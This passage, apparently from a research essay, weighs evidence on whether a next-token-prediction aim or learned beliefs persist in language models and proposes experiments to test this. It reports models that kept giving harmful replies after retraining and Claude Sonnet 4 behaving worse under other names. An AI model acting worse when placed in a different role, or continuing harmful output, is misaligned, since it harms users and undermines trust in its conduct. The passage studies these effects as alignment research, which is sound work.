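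Existing results mainly concern the change in training objective. Some effects last through reinforcement learning, so next-token prediction can't be the whole explanation unless the aim of predicting the next token lasts too. The other three readings are compatible with both the effects that last and those that fade. Finetuning on conversations is a weaker test than reinforcement learning because it usually still trains the model to predict the next token.

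There is no comparably direct evidence about false descriptions. Krasheninnikov's models relied less on unreliable sources, but the experiment measured how they answered questions, not how they behaved. After retraining, Vaugrante's smaller models mostly stopped calling themselves harmful but still gave harmful replies, as we would expect if a desire or habit had outlasted a belief. But they had learned the harmful behavior from demonstrations, and the retraining didn't involve learning that a description was wrong.

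Kutasov's renamed AI comes closer to a good test, because the new name suggests that what the model has learned about Claude doesn't apply. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under other names, which is evidence against a desire for good conduct that persists in every role. The result could still be consistent with a desire that belongs only to the Claude character. A researcher could run a cleaner test on the model that read about kilometers by telling it that the documents were about a different system, then checking which units it uses when nobody mentions the correction.

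No one seems to have tested whether models try to make their surroundings more predictable. Base models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, which makes the text very easy to predict. But repetition in a prompt also makes further repetition more likely, so these loops could arise without an aim. A better experiment would let a post-trained model choose whether varied text or one repeated sentence appears in its context between tasks, where the choice wouldn't affect its work. Consistently choosing the repeated sentence would be some evidence for the standing-desire reading, particularly if the model chose differently when choosing for another system's context.

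The experiment would be much harder to interpret with a base model. Any choice it wrote down would be a prediction of what some character would choose, so a preference for monotony or variety could be the character's and wouldn't show whether the model itself wanted to predict the next token.
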